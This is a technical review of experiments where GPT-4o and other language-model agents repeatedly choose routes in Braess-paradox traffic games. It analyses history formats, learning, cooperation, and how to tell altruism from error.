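The prompt gives the history of past rounds as either a full chat or a summary. The full chat repeats the whole exchange so far, including everything the model wrote. The summary lists the facts of each past round, including every result the program reported, but leaves out the model's replies.

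The record gives either the agent's payoff (the points it earned) or its regret (how many more points it could have earned on the best route, given what the other agents did).

**Own choice or everyone's.** The record gives either the agent's own route alone or also the number of drivers on every route.

The format that gives payoffs and everyone's choices has three lines for each past round. In one sample from the network without the shortcut, the first line gives the agent's route (O-R-D), the second gives the number of drivers on each route (13 on O-R-D and five on O-L-D), and the third gives the agent's payoff (60 points).

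The agent was one of 13 drivers on O-R-D, so it lost 340 of its 400 points. If it had chosen O-L-D, it would have been the sixth driver there and lost 270. A regret format would therefore replace the last line with a regret of 70, and an own-choice format would drop the middle line.

Goodyear and colleagues label the formats with letters, such as S-RO for summary, regret, own choice. In their text and sample prompts, O means own and E means everyone, but one table describes the O formats as including other drivers' actions. The table is wrong, because the O sample prompts contain no counts of other drivers. A reader who relied on it would reverse the finding about whether seeing everyone's choices helps.

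The formats with payoffs and everyone's choices contain the most information. An agent that knows the costs and the number of drivers on each route can calculate its own regret, as in the example above. It can tell from the rules, without any history, that the shortcut is dominant.

The prompts are also slightly inconsistent. Every agent reads in the rules that it will learn its payoff and the number of drivers on each route after each round, but only the two formats that include both payoffs and everyone's choices provide this information.

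### How many agents took the shortcut

The table shows the average number of drivers on the shortcut, out of 18. In equilibrium all of them take it.

| What the record contains | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, everyone's choices | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoff, own choice | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret, own choice | 17.52 | 17.71 |

Goodyear and colleagues call the advantage of summaries their clearest finding. That holds across both networks, but in this one, switching from payoffs to regret made about as much difference. Averaged over the other settings, summaries raised the number of drivers on the shortcut from 10.1 to 15.5, and regret raised it from 9.9 to 15.6. Hiding the other drivers' choices raised it from 10.7 to 14.8.

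These effects are not additive. Starting from full chat with payoffs and everyone's choices, any one change adds between 3.5 and 6.1 drivers to the shortcut. Any two changes bring the number of drivers there to at least 15.9, and the third then adds little. An experimenter who tested the regret format only with summaries and own choices would see little effect, because most agents were already on the shortcut.

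The human average of 14.82 and the learning programs' averages of just under 14 fall inside this range, so GPT-4o used the shortcut either more or less than people did, depending on the format. Treating the averages as equilibria among altruists would give the same model an altruism weight of about 0.8 in one format and less than 0.2 in another.

In the published row for full chat with regret and own choice, the average numbers of drivers on the three routes add up to 18.42, although there were only 18 drivers. At least one of these averages must be wrong, but the discrepancy is too small to change the overall findings.

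### What the bracketed figures measure

Goodyear and colleagues print a figure in brackets beside each average. For the language models, these figures cannot be standard errors (a measure of how uncertain an average is), although the caption and text suggest that they are. In the network without the shortcut, the bracketed figure for full chat with payoffs and everyone's choices is 7.26 drivers. A route can carry between 0 and 18 drivers, so the largest possible standard error across three trials is 6, and it is smaller with more trials.

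The figures make sense as standard deviations of the number of drivers on each route across rounds and trials. A standard deviation of 7.26 around an average of nine means that a typical round had about 16 drivers on one route and two on the other. This fits the paper's finding that only about 15% of the agents were on the less crowded route in the full-chat formats.

The bracketed figures for the learning programs must measure something else, because they range from 0.01 to 0.03, while chance alone would change the number of drivers on a route by about two from one round to the next. They look like standard errors, so the table appears to mix two measures.

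If the bracketed figures are standard errors, the gap between 4.74 and 8.25 could be noise. If they are standard deviations, readers also need the number of trials to work out the uncertainty of the averages. The largest gaps between formats are hard to attribute to chance, but small ones, such as 17.36 against 17.71, shouldn't be treated as evidence of a difference.

### Avoiders crowding onto one route

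The standard deviations also change how to interpret the lowest average, which was 4.74 agents on the shortcut when agents had full chat, payoffs and everyone's choices. Random choice would have put six there, so these agents were avoiding it. The average is also close to the social optimum of two to four drivers, which might suggest that they were coordinating for the good of the group.

About 6.4 agents took O-L-D on average and 6.9 took O-R-D, but the standard deviations were 6.59 and 6.88, while the number on the shortcut varied much less. Nearly all the agents avoiding the shortcut must therefore have taken the same outer route in a typical round, sometimes O-L-D and sometimes O-R-D.

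If five agents take the shortcut and the other 13 take O-L-D, all 18 use O-L, and each of the 13 has a cost of 180 + 210 = 390 points, the highest possible in the game. The five on the shortcut each have a cost of 230. Any one of the 13 could have cut its cost to 240 by taking the shortcut, or to 270 by moving to the empty outer route. The average cost is about 346, much closer to the selfish equilibrium of 360 than to the optimum of 297.8.

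A report of how many drivers took the shortcut should also give the split between the two outer routes in each round. The average numbers on those routes are not enough, because they are nearly equal even when a crowd of drivers moves back and forth between the routes.

### The network without the shortcut

Averages hide the same problem when there are only two routes. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route, and the agents' averages were close to nine in most formats. But in a typical full-chat round, about 15 of the 18 drivers took the same route. With summaries, the split was closer to 11 and 7, about what you would expect if each driver tossed a coin.

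The figures below are estimates of the agents' average travel cost per driver in each network, in points, based on the averages and standard deviations.

| History format | Without the shortcut | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat, payoff, everyone | 359 | 349 |
| Full chat, payoff, own | 358 | 325 |
| Full chat, regret, everyone | 350 | 329 |
| Full chat, regret, own | 371 | about 355 |
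| Summary, payoff, everyone | 314 | 319 |
| Summary, payoff, own | 306 | 347 |
| Summary, regret, everyone | 310 | 356 |
| Summary, regret, own | 306 | 358 |
| *Equilibrium* | *300* | *360* |

Opening the shortcut made the agents worse off in all four summary formats, as Braess's paradox predicts, but better off in all four full-chat formats. Without the shortcut, the full-chat agents shared the two identical roads so badly that opening it could hardly make them worse off. Goodyear and colleagues likewise report that summaries led to much higher payoffs than full chat without the shortcut, and generally lower payoffs once it was open. A team that used only full chat would have wrongly concluded that the paradox disappears with language-model agents.

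Under full chat with regret and own choice, an average of 17.52 of the 18 agents took the shortcut, almost a perfect equilibrium. The same condition produced the most lopsided splits without the shortcut, typically 17 to one. Drivers should all make the same choice when the shortcut is open, but they should split evenly between the two routes when there is no shortcut. An even split is difficult for copies of one model that have read similar histories.

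*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes this difficulty for agents that share a limited resource. When the agents apply similar reasoning to the same history, their choices become correlated and the swings in load grow. If they all chose at random with the same probability instead, their choices would be independent and the load would stay fairly even.

Ezaki and colleagues observed such a swing step by step with 50 copies of gpt-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, on two identical roads. Each agent saw only its own road and travel time for the last five days. In one run, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other. All 29 on the slower road switched, 19 of the other 21 stayed, and the split became 48 to 2. After that, almost every agent changed roads every day, and the average trip took 96 minutes, compared with 60 for an even split.

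Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, found similar instability on three standard traffic networks, which they did not set up as Braess tests. One DeepSeek-V3.1 agent represented all the travellers between two places and decided each day what share should take each route, with the full dialogue in its prompt. When the agent set the shares directly, traffic was still fluctuating strongly after 50 days in all but one case. Sun and Li attribute this to the agent not making smaller adjustments over time. When the agent only chose which routes to favour and a fixed rule made ever smaller changes to the shares, traffic settled within about ten days.

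However, language-model agents can settle into a split between two routes. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents chose between two routes for 20 days, and the travel times on the routes quickly became equal. The design made the agents somewhat reluctant to change a route that was good enough, which probably helped keep them from all switching at once.

### Regret, switching and Kendall's τ

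Besides counting drivers, Goodyear and colleagues measured how far the agents were from equilibrium play in three other ways.

Regret has a convenient form when the shortcut is open, because the shortcut is always the best route. If *a* drivers are on O-L-D and *b* on O-R-D, the total regret of the group is

20(*a* + *b*) + 10(*a*² + *b*²).

A lone avoider contributes 30 points, and the squared terms make regret rise steeply when avoiders crowd together. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, regret is about 114 points per driver for full chat with payoffs and everyone's choices, 26 for the matching summary format, and under 7 for the other three summary formats. Goodyear and colleagues describe regret as near zero with summaries, which slightly understates the 26-point result. They report that summaries cut regret by a factor of four to five in the network without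 the shortcut.

The agents' regret of 114 is almost the same as the 115 expected if all 18 drivers avoided the shortcut and tossed coins between the outer routes. But the agents behaved quite differently, with about five taking the shortcut and most of the rest on the same outer route. Regret measures how much drivers lost through their choices, and different patterns of choices can lead to the same loss.

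Switching is the number of times an agent changes its route from one round to the next, at most 39 in a 40-round game. Summaries reduced switching in both networks, and so did hiding the other drivers' choices. Regret records reduced switching considerably when the shortcut was open, but not reliably when it was closed, where neither route is better in equilibrium. Agents given summaries, regret records and only their own choices switched less often than either learning program.

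Few switches mean that play is stable, but an agent that takes the same outer route 40 times also never switches. Ezaki and colleagues give an extreme example from one condition of their two-road game. Only 7% of agents changed roads from day to day, while about 96% were on the same congested road, and any one of them could have saved more than an hour by switching.

Kendall's τ measures whether a group gets steadily closer to equilibrium. For each round, Goodyear and colleagues add up how far the number of drivers on each route is from its equilibrium value. With the shortcut open, this sum is twice the number of drivers who avoid the shortcut. They then calculate τ by comparing every pair of rounds. It is −1 if the later round in every pair is closer to equilibrium, +1 if it is further away, and near 0 if there is no trend.

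When the shortcut was closed, τ was negative in the summary formats and scattered around zero in the full-chat formats. When it was open, τ was most negative in the summary formats and also clearly negative in the full-chat format with regret and own choice.

Goodyear and colleagues warn that τ is not very informative about groups that start at the equilibrium or never reach it, and that a more negative value does not mean faster learning. In one hypothetical group, 12 drivers avoid the shortcut in round 1, and everyone takes it from round 2 onwards. With the usual correction for ties, τ is only about −0.22, because nothing changes after the second round. In another, all 18 drivers avoid the shortcut at first and one more switches to it every four rounds, so nine are still avoiding it at the end. Their τ is −0.96, which makes the second group look far better than the first even though half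 its drivers never take the shortcut.

The real data contain a similar case. Based on τ, Goodyear and colleagues single out the format with regret and own choice as the full-chat format that converged best without the shortcut, but its splits were the most uneven of all eight formats.

Two trials of that format with the shortcut open have no τ value, because the distance from equilibrium never changed. The format averaged 17.52 drivers on the shortcut, so nearly all the agents in those two trials must have taken it from the first round. In every format, the first prompt of a game contains no past rounds, so the formats differed only from the second round onwards. Agents in the full-chat groups therefore probably learned some of their avoidance of the shortcut during play.

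### Why the format might matter

Goodyear and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' written reasoning. They found that agents in full chat often reacted only to the previous round, even though the whole record was in the prompt. Summaries seemed to help agents draw on patterns over many rounds. Regret gave them a direct sign of which route was better, while payoffs led them to think about the risk of congestion and reach less definite conclusions.

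Agents that could see everyone's choices tried to predict what the others would do next, but they often predicted wrongly or failed to act on the prediction. One agent in the two-route network expected some drivers to leave O-R-D for O-L-D because O-R-D had cost more, and then switched to O-L-D itself. In the Braess network, an agent with full chat, payoffs and everyone's choices rejected every route that began with O-L because O-L was congested, and favored O-R-D because nobody was on it. It overlooked that O-L costs at most 180 points, even when full, while O-R always costs 210.

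These examples come from one agent in the last round of one trial for each format, and Goodyear and colleagues call their observations anecdotal. A model's written explanation may also differ from whatever produced its choice. Still, the account fits the standard deviations, which suggest that agents bunched together, as they would if they chose the road that was empty in the previous round.

An agent shown its past payoffs can also make the Q-learners' mistake of comparing routes using results from different rounds. An agent shown its regret avoids this mistake because the experimenters' program has already compared the routes within each round. If it has always taken the shortcut, it sees zero regret for every round and only has to keep taking the shortcut.

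That makes the regret formats a weaker test of reasoning. They show that GPT-4o can choose the best route when the feedback points to it, but not that it can work out from the costs that the shortcut is dominant. They also leave out information that a driver who cared about the others would want. In the format that produced play closest to equilibrium, an agent sees neither how many drivers are on each road nor how many points it is losing to congestion, so it cannot tell from its record that the group is doing badly.

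The comparison between full chat and summary has a different weakness, because summaries both make the prompt much shorter and remove the model's own earlier reasoning. If an agent decides in round 3 that O-L is too crowded, with full chat it sees that argument again in every later round. Goodyear and colleagues can't tell whether the length of the transcript or the repetition of old arguments caused the worse results with full chat. A summary that keeps the model's one-line reason for each choice could separate the two effects.

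*State Design Matters* provides some independent support for the effect of summaries. It varied how language models received the record of earlier steps in other sequential tasks, without changing the models, and found that summaries improved performance by reducing noise. Sun and Li also suggest summarising older days or keeping only the most recent ones, though mainly because long histories take up space in the prompt.

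### Whether the results hold for other models

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment on a Braess network with a model released in 2025 or 2026. Goodyear and colleagues proposed testing models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, but cited cost as the obstacle. Such models might well identify the shortcut as dominant from the rules alone, in which case the history format would matter much less.

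The closest evidence from newer models comes from the two-road game of Ezaki and colleagues, and it conflicts with one of the GPT-4o findings. Their agents swung sharply between the roads when they saw only their own past trips. Adding the previous day's travel times for both roads cut the average trip from 96 to 71 minutes. The GPT-4o agents given a summary of their own routes and payoffs, however, split almost as evenly as if they had chosen at random. The cause of the conflict is unclear because the two experiments differ in the model, the number of agents, the length of the history and the wording of the prompt. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that hiding information about other drivers steadies language-model agents in general.

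Cooperation also varies widely between models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play a set of standard games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates were 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini, 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, 48.4% for GPT-5.4 and 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o Mini is a smaller model than the one in the driving experiment, and players in a two-player dilemma don't have to split between two outer routes. Still, the range is wide enough that one OpenAI model from 2024 is a poor guide to what another model would do on the same roads.

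A repeat could usefully test just two of the eight formats, full chat with payoffs and everyone's choices, and summaries with regret and the agent's own choice. These gave the highest and lowest shortcut use for GPT-4o, a difference of 13 drivers. If a newer model took the shortcut equally often in both, its behaviour would at least not depend on that difference in formatting. If the gap remained, a result from only one of the formats would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

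## Checking whether agents learn over repeated rounds

Over repeated rounds in a Braess network, a driver can learn two different things: that the shortcut is always the fastest route for whoever takes it, and that all the drivers would have shorter trips if they all stayed off it. The first lesson moves drivers onto the shortcut and the second moves them off it, so reporting that agents "learned" means little without specifying which lesson they learned.

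A language model can learn during a game only from the record of past rounds in its prompt. Goodyear and colleagues use the standard term "in-context learning" for a model adapting to information in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. An easy control is to call an agent 40 times with an empty history. Its choices will vary by chance but cannot drift, because every call is identical. A trend in a real game that is too large to be chance must therefore come from the history.

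### What each kind of learning looks like

The table compares 18 drivers who choose at random with groups that have fully learned one lesson or the other.

| | Random choice | All on the shortcut | All avoiding, split 9–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers on the shortcut | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Average travel cost | 304.4 | 360 | 300 |
| Average regret | 58 | 0 | 110 |

When a group starts by choosing routes at random and learns to avoid the shortcut, each driver loses only about four fewer points, a difference an experimenter could easily miss. The group's regret nearly doubles, because each driver could have lost 190 points instead of 300 by being the only one to take the shortcut. Someone who looked only at regret would therefore think the group was getting worse at the game.

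The speed of the change is also evidence of how the agents choose routes. An agent that works out from the rules that the shortcut is dominant takes it in round 1 and has nothing left to learn about its own best route. Agents that chose the best reply to the previous round would all be on the shortcut by round 2. If the number of agents on the shortcut rises over dozens of rounds, they are using a slower process, such as trial and error.

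GPT-4o agents with full chat histories seem to have moved off the shortcut during play, but they crowded onto one outer route. They learned neither the equilibrium, which uses the shortcut, nor the efficient even split between the outer routes.

### A known last round

Perfectly selfish drivers who know the game lasts 40 rounds reason backward from the last round and take the shortcut in every round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

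The argument requires each driver to be sure that the others are selfish and will reason the same way. A selfish driver might instead know that the other 17 will split evenly over the outer routes until someone takes the shortcut, after which all 17 will take it for the rest of the game. If the driver takes the shortcut in round 39, it loses 190 points in that round and 360 in round 40, or 550 in total. If it waits until round 40, it loses 300 and then 190, or 490 in total. Waiting is better by 60 points, and the same comparison holds for every earlier pair of rounds, so the driver's best plan is to avoid the shortcut for 39 rounds and take it in the last.

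Avoiding the shortcut in a 40-round game doesn't prove that an agent cares about the others, even though backward induction predicts that selfish agents won't avoid it. A selfish agent may avoid the shortcut because it expects the others to respond to what it does. If agents mostly stop avoiding the shortcut just before a known end, they were probably avoiding it because of its effect on later rounds.

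Agents can respond to the end of the game only if they have information about when it will come. A person in a laboratory can guess from the length of the session, but a language model has only its prompt. The experimenter should state either the number of rounds or the chance of another round in the prompt, and publish the wording.

### What changes when the game is open-ended

Suppose now that after each round there is a fixed chance *p* of another, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The drivers start with nine on each outer route, and each loses 300 points per round. If one driver switches to the shortcut, it loses 190 points in that round, 110 fewer than before. If everyone then takes the shortcut in every later round, each driver loses 360 points per round, 60 more than at the start.

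The expected number of further rounds is *p* / (1 − *p*), so a selfish driver stays on its outer route if

60 × *p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ 110, or *p* ≥ 110/170, which is about 0.65.

At that value the game lasts just under three rounds on average. If *p* is 0.975, the average is 40 rounds, and a driver who takes the shortcut gains 110 points but can expect to lose 2,340 afterwards.

The threat of returning to the equilibrium doesn't deter drivers from taking the shortcut when the last round is known. It does in an open-ended game, because a driver who gains by taking the shortcut always risks slower trips in later rounds. The threat is also credible, since taking the shortcut is each driver's best choice once the others are taking it.

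The punishment can be temporary. When *p* is 0.975, the driver loses an expected 115.5 points over two rounds with everyone on the shortcut, slightly more than the 110 it gained. The drivers could then return to the outer routes.

Some forms of cooperation can be sustained with a chance below 0.65. Suppose the experimenter's program randomly picks six drivers each round to take the shortcut and sends six along each outer route. The average cost is again 300, but a driver assigned to an outer route would save only 80 points by disobeying, so the threshold falls to 80/140, or about 0.57.

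An open-ended game makes it possible, but not necessarily likely, that selfish drivers will avoid the shortcut. All 18 taking the shortcut in every round remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts. Both full avoidance and full use of the shortcut are then consistent with the theory, so an experimenter can't use it to call either one a mistake.

### Why 18 drivers find avoidance hard to learn

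Trial and error leads agents away from jointly avoiding the shortcut, because an agent that experiments alone will never find that avoiding it lowers its own cost. When everyone is on the shortcut, an agent that switches alone to an outer route pays 390 instead of 360. Six agents must switch together, three to each outer route, for those who switch to pay 360 again, and the twelve who stay then pay only 300.

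Avoiding the shortcut also stops helping drivers who crowd onto one outer route. Once 15 of the 18 take the same one, each of them has a cost of 360, as much as in the selfish equilibrium. GPT-4o agents with full-chat histories typically split about that unevenly when there was no shortcut. The split doesn't have to be perfect, though. If every driver tosses a coin to choose between the outer routes, the average cost is 305, and the chance of another round needed to sustain avoidance rises only from 0.65 to 0.68.

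Drivers who see only their own results can't tell when someone has taken the shortcut. If one driver switches from O-L-D to the shortcut route, the travel cost on O-L-D stays at 300 because that driver still uses O-L. The cost on O-R-D rises to 310, but it would rise by the same amount if the driver switched to O-R-D instead. A driver who punished every rise to 310 would therefore often punish harmless switches. Seeing the number of drivers on every route would let drivers distinguish the two cases, but not identify who switched.

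The more drivers there are, the more likely it is that at least one takes the shortcut by mistake. If each driver does so in 1% of rounds, a group of 18 will have at least one mistake in about one round in six, compared with one in fifty for a group of two. A group of 18 that responds to the first mistake by taking the shortcut permanently would stop avoiding it after about six rounds on average.

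Language models have shown this kind of severity in smaller games. Sun and Li, reviewing earlier work, report that in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4 was often "unforgiving" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also rarely learned to take turns in a game where both players wanted to make the same choice but preferred different ones. Both habits would hurt the 18 drivers, who need to recover from accidents and might need to take turns on the shortcut. In another experiment that Sun and Li describe, two GPT-4 players cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when their prompts told both to value cooperation, but cooperation largely ended when one player was selfish. These results come from two-player games with an older model, so they suggest what to look for in a larger group but don't predict how a current model would drive.

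### Features that a test should vary

At least three features of the game affect whether agents can keep avoiding the shortcut: whether they see the counts on every route, whether they can exchange messages, and whether they know when the game ends. Goodyear and colleagues varied the first and found that GPT-4o agents avoided the shortcut more when they could see everyone's choices, but much of that avoidance was the crowding described above. Seeing the counts may help only agents that already have a way to divide themselves between the outer routes.

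Messages between agents don't change the route costs or bind anyone, so selfish drivers who know which round is last should still take the shortcut, however much they talk. But messages can combine a promise to avoid the shortcut with an agreement on who takes which route. To separate the two, the experimenter can add a condition without messages in which the prompt suggests that, if agents avoid the shortcut, even-numbered agents take O-L-D and odd-numbered agents take O-R-D. The sample summary prompts that Goodyear and colleagues print already tell the agent its number, so agents could in principle have found this rule themselves.

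Some evidence suggests that language models can learn mutual restraint without exchanging messages. Sun and Li describe a study in which GPT-4 agents ran competing firms. Without communication, their prices settled above the competitive level but below what a monopolist would charge. When the firms could exchange messages, prices approached the cartel level, and did so faster. High prices help the firms, just as avoiding the added road helps the drivers, but a firm that undercuts a rival is far easier to spot than one driver among 18 who takes that road.

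To test whether knowing when the game ends affects play, an experimenter can compare a game that agents know will last 40 rounds with one that continues after each round with probability *p* = 0.975. Both average 40 rounds, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from the amount of experience. A few very long games could distort the comparison, so it is better to draw the random lengths in advance and use the same ones in every condition.

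Crossing the three features gives eight conditions. With ten games in each, averaging 40 rounds, the experiment needs about 57,600 calls to the model. A smaller first step is to compare only the early rounds of open-ended games with *p* at 0.5 and at 0.975. The lower value is below both thresholds calculated above. Agents that avoid the shortcut because of its future consequences should do so more often at 0.975. Avoidance out of habit or confusion should not depend on *p*.

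The experimenter can also replace one agent with a program that takes the shortcut in round 10 and then returns to its outer route. If the others follow it onto the shortcut in round 11, they are responding to its choice. Whether they go back to the outer routes afterwards shows how forgiving they are. Repeating the test with the route counts hidden checks whether they are only reacting to a rise in their own travel costs.

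### Learning on simpler roads

Most published studies of repeated route choice with language models use networks other than Braess networks. The four studies below were not designed to test the Braess paradox, and no route is dominant in those whose route costs are known. They can show agents finding a good route for themselves, but they provide little evidence about whether agents learn to avoid a tempting one.

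In the two-road network of *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, the first road takes 20 minutes plus 3 per driver, and the second takes 40 minutes plus 1 per driver. All 40 agents chose the first road on day 1, presumably because it is faster when empty, and each trip took 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 agents were on the first road and 25 on the second. Both roads then took 65 minutes, and the agents kept the same routes for the rest of the 20 days.

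The agents had clearly found the equilibrium. The network was a poor test of whether they would learn to cooperate, because perfect cooperation would shorten the average trip by only about half a minute. The best possible arrangement puts 12 or 13 drivers on the first road and averages 64.4 minutes.

Some of the learning also came from the agents' prompts, which made them reluctant to change and asked them to consider that others would be adjusting too. The researchers tested these features in a separate game, in which 40 agents chose when to leave for work. Agents without the reminder about others left earlier and earlier to escape congestion. Those without the reluctance to change overreacted to delays and settled more slowly or not at all. A test of whether agents learn in a Braess network should therefore start with a plain prompt and add such instructions one at a time.

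Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *Agentic Large Language Models for day-to-day route choices*, gave the LLMTraveler agent a memory of past trips and a set of personality traits. When all the travellers shared one origin and destination, its route switching matched laboratory data in ways that traditional models couldn't fully reproduce. On the Ortúzar and Willumsen network, a standard test network with several origins and destinations, it performed comparably to a statistical choice model and reinforcement learning. The researchers claim only a partial match with human behaviour. Sun and Li, citing a 2024 version of the work, report that the travellers kept changing routes long into the game even when two routes were identical, so traffic fluctuated around the equilibrium without settling.

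### Comparing models with people

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments*, used a network in which cooperation would be easier to see. Nine drivers chose between a local road and an expressway, and the other six chose between a second local road and the same expressway. In equilibrium, seven drivers use the expressway and everyone's travel time is about 16. At the social optimum, only five use it and the average time is 14.13, nearly 12% lower. As in a Braess network, the group does better when some drivers stay off a road that would save them time.

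The researchers tested five groups each of people, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and reinforcement learners. Each group played 40 days with four decisions a day. The table gives the 15 drivers' total travel time per decision, averaged over the whole experiment. The equilibrium total is about 240 and the optimal total about 212.

| Drivers | Total travel time | Compared with equilibrium | Route changes per driver per day |
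|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learners | 245.8 | +2% | 0.71 |
| People | 270.4 | +13% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 339.2 | +41% | 1.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 369.9 | +54% | 0.17 |

None of the four did better than the equilibrium on average, but these averages make the language models' play by the end look worse than it was. The expressway becomes extremely slow when crowded. If all 15 drivers took it, their total travel time would be about 3,590, and fewer than five such decisions out of 160 would account for GPT-4o's entire excess over the equilibrium. Travel times fell during the experiment, and the researchers report heavy congestion in its early stages.

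For the last 40 decisions, the researchers calculated how closely the numbers on each road matched the equilibrium, with 1 as a perfect match. People scored 0.973, GPT-4o 0.925 and GPT-3.5 0.900. GPT-3.5 was closer to the social optimum than to the equilibrium, at 0.945, and had been moving towards it. This may be the second kind of learning, but it could also reflect a reluctance to switch routes. About nine in ten GPT-3.5 agents kept to their route regardless of traffic. Many had moved to the local roads after the early congestion, and few went back. The researchers attribute the light use of the expressway to caution about its unpredictable delays. Cooperation would also keep agents off the expressway, and the experiment has no condition that distinguishes it from caution.

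Similarity scores are a poor way to distinguish the equilibrium from the optimum. People scored 0.973 for similarity to the equilibrium and 0.961 for similarity to the optimum, although the two differ by two drivers out of seven on the expressway. The number of drivers on that road is easier to interpret.

GPT-4o changed routes more often than people did, and its switching rate never settled. At the start, 39% of its agents chose whichever route had just been faster, compared with 23% of people. When many drivers follow that rule at once, they crowd the route they all expect to be clear. As people gained experience, the share who kept to their route rose from 40% to 64%.

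Each model agent ran as one continuing conversation, similar to the full-chat format that produced unstable play in the 18-driver network. That format may explain part of the gap between GPT-4o and people. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

Group averages can hide how few drivers are learning. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) reports the choices of 15 people over 160 rounds on roads with the same layout. Six of them substantially changed how they chose during the game. Others kept a steady balance between their two routes or strongly preferred one throughout. Experimenters comparing agents with people should plot each driver separately, since 18 copies of one model might match the human average while all learning in the same way.

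### When the update rule does the learning

Sun and Li steadied their traffic by having the agent only name the routes it favoured each day, while a fixed formula changed each route's share of the traffic. In one version of the formula, every route the agent does not name loses a fraction 1 / (3 + *t*) of its traffic on day *t*, counting from 0. Traffic settled close to equilibrium even on the largest of the three test networks, a simplified map of Sioux Falls with 528 origin-destination pairs.

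The formula makes traffic settle whatever the agent has learned. If the 18-driver network starts with six drivers on each route and the agent names the shortcut every day, 16 drivers are on the shortcut after ten updates and more than 17 by round 40. The graph would look like steady learning, although the agent's judgement never changed. Traffic also settled about as quickly when Sun and Li replaced the model's judgement with a rule that always named the fastest route. An experimenter who uses this method should publish the routes the agent named each day, because any learning would show up there.

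An agent that represents all the travellers between two places is also unsuitable for testing cooperation in the 18-driver network. All the drivers share one origin and one destination, so a single agent would control all the traffic. If it found that sending fewer drivers over the shortcut reduced travel times, it could do so to improve its own result, without having to trust another driver or resist a private gain.

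### Forgetting that a route exists

A limited memory can also keep drivers off the shortcut. Alqithami (2026), in *Endogenous Information in Routing Games*, analyses travellers who can choose only among routes they remember or that a navigation system shows them. In one example, a road always takes one hour, and a second takes an hour multiplied by the share of traffic using it. If all drivers know both roads, they all use the second, and the trip lasts an hour. If half of them have forgotten the second road, the average travel time falls to 45 minutes. Alqithami proves that on any network with at least two different routes, travel times can be set so that drivers are slower when they know more of the routes. The work is theoretical and includes no data on how people or language models behave.

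It does suggest an experiment for the 18-driver network, in which the experimenter removes the shortcut from the prompts of 12 drivers. If those 12 split evenly between the outer routes and the other six are selfish, the six will take the shortcut. The average cost should then fall from 360 to 300, the same average as if all 18 had learned to avoid the shortcut.

Shortening the history in an ordinary prompt would not make agents avoid the shortcut for longer, because the rules list every route in every round. The experimenter would have to drop that list and let agents choose only from routes in their recent record, plus an occasional route suggested by the program. An agent that kept taking the shortcut would then always have it as an option, but one that avoided it for longer than the record covers would lose it until the program suggested it again. Avoidance should last longer with a record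 of two rounds than with one of 20, even if the agents are entirely selfish.

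## Telling altruism from error and from instructions

In this test, altruism means accepting a higher cost because doing so lowers the cost to others. A driver who avoids the shortcut in the 18-driver network always accepts a higher cost, but an experimenter can't tell from that choice alone whether the driver made it for the others' benefit. The experimenter has to change how much the others gain and see whether the driver's choice changes too.

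*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) similarly defines altruism as an immediate sacrifice for the benefit of the group, distinct from cooperation, which can be a selfish strategy that benefits the agent later. Selfish drivers can cooperate for this reason when the game goes on long enough, so the simplest test of altruism is a single round, with a prompt stating that no other round will follow.

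Goodyear and colleagues told their GPT-4o agents to maximise their own payoff, so an agent would have had to disobey to act altruistically. Their experiment measures how well the agents followed an instruction to be selfish, and gives little evidence of what they would have done without it.

### Other reasons to avoid the shortcut

The simplest explanation other than altruism is miscalculation. An agent may leave itself out of the traffic count, or forget that a congestible road never costs more than 180 points. Such mistakes can lead it to choose any route, but they shouldn't depend on whether the other drivers benefit.

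Fear of congestion is a more specific error. The shortcut route uses both congestible roads, and an agent may prefer losing a fixed 210 points to losing an amount it can't predict. Caution doesn't justify that preference here, because a congestible road takes fewer points than a fixed segment even when full. An agent may still assume a crowded road is worse without comparing the numbers. One of the GPT-4o drivers considered how congested the shortcut would become if every driver reasoned the same way and took it.

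An agent may also choose at random, even when it knows the best action. In *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation between language models, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o sometimes recognised that an action was dominant but still submitted a randomised choice to "stay unpredictable". *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites the GPT-4o driving experiment among studies whose agents behaved more randomly than strategically. That description may fit the results for some of the history formats, but not for those in which nearly all 18 drivers took the shortcut.

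In a single round, a selfish driver has no reason to avoid the shortcut even if it expects the others to, since the shortcut is dominant. That expectation is a reason to avoid it only for a driver who follows a rule such as "do your share if the others do theirs", which economists call conditional cooperation. This rule and altruism lead to opposite choices. When the others avoid the shortcut, a conditional cooperator avoids it too, but an altruist has less reason to, because taking the shortcut would slow fewer drivers.

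A selfish agent might also reason that the other 17 drivers are copies of itself and will choose as it does. If all 18 must take the same route, the shortcut is best, at 360 points each compared with 390 on either outer route. But copies can also share a probability of taking each route. If each takes the shortcut with probability *q* and otherwise tosses a coin between the outer routes, it uses each congestible road with probability *p* = (1 + *q*) / 2. Its expected cost is

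340*p*² − 400*p* + 420,

which is lowest when *p* is about 0.59 and *q* about 0.18. Around three of the 18 would then take the shortcut, at an average cost of 302.4 points. Selfish agents that reasoned this way would therefore look almost exactly like a group at the social optimum.

Finally, an agent may avoid the shortcut because it was prompted to help the group, or because it recalls a textbook account of the paradox. The tests below check only for the effect of the prompt, so recall must be tested separately.

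### A paired test with numbers

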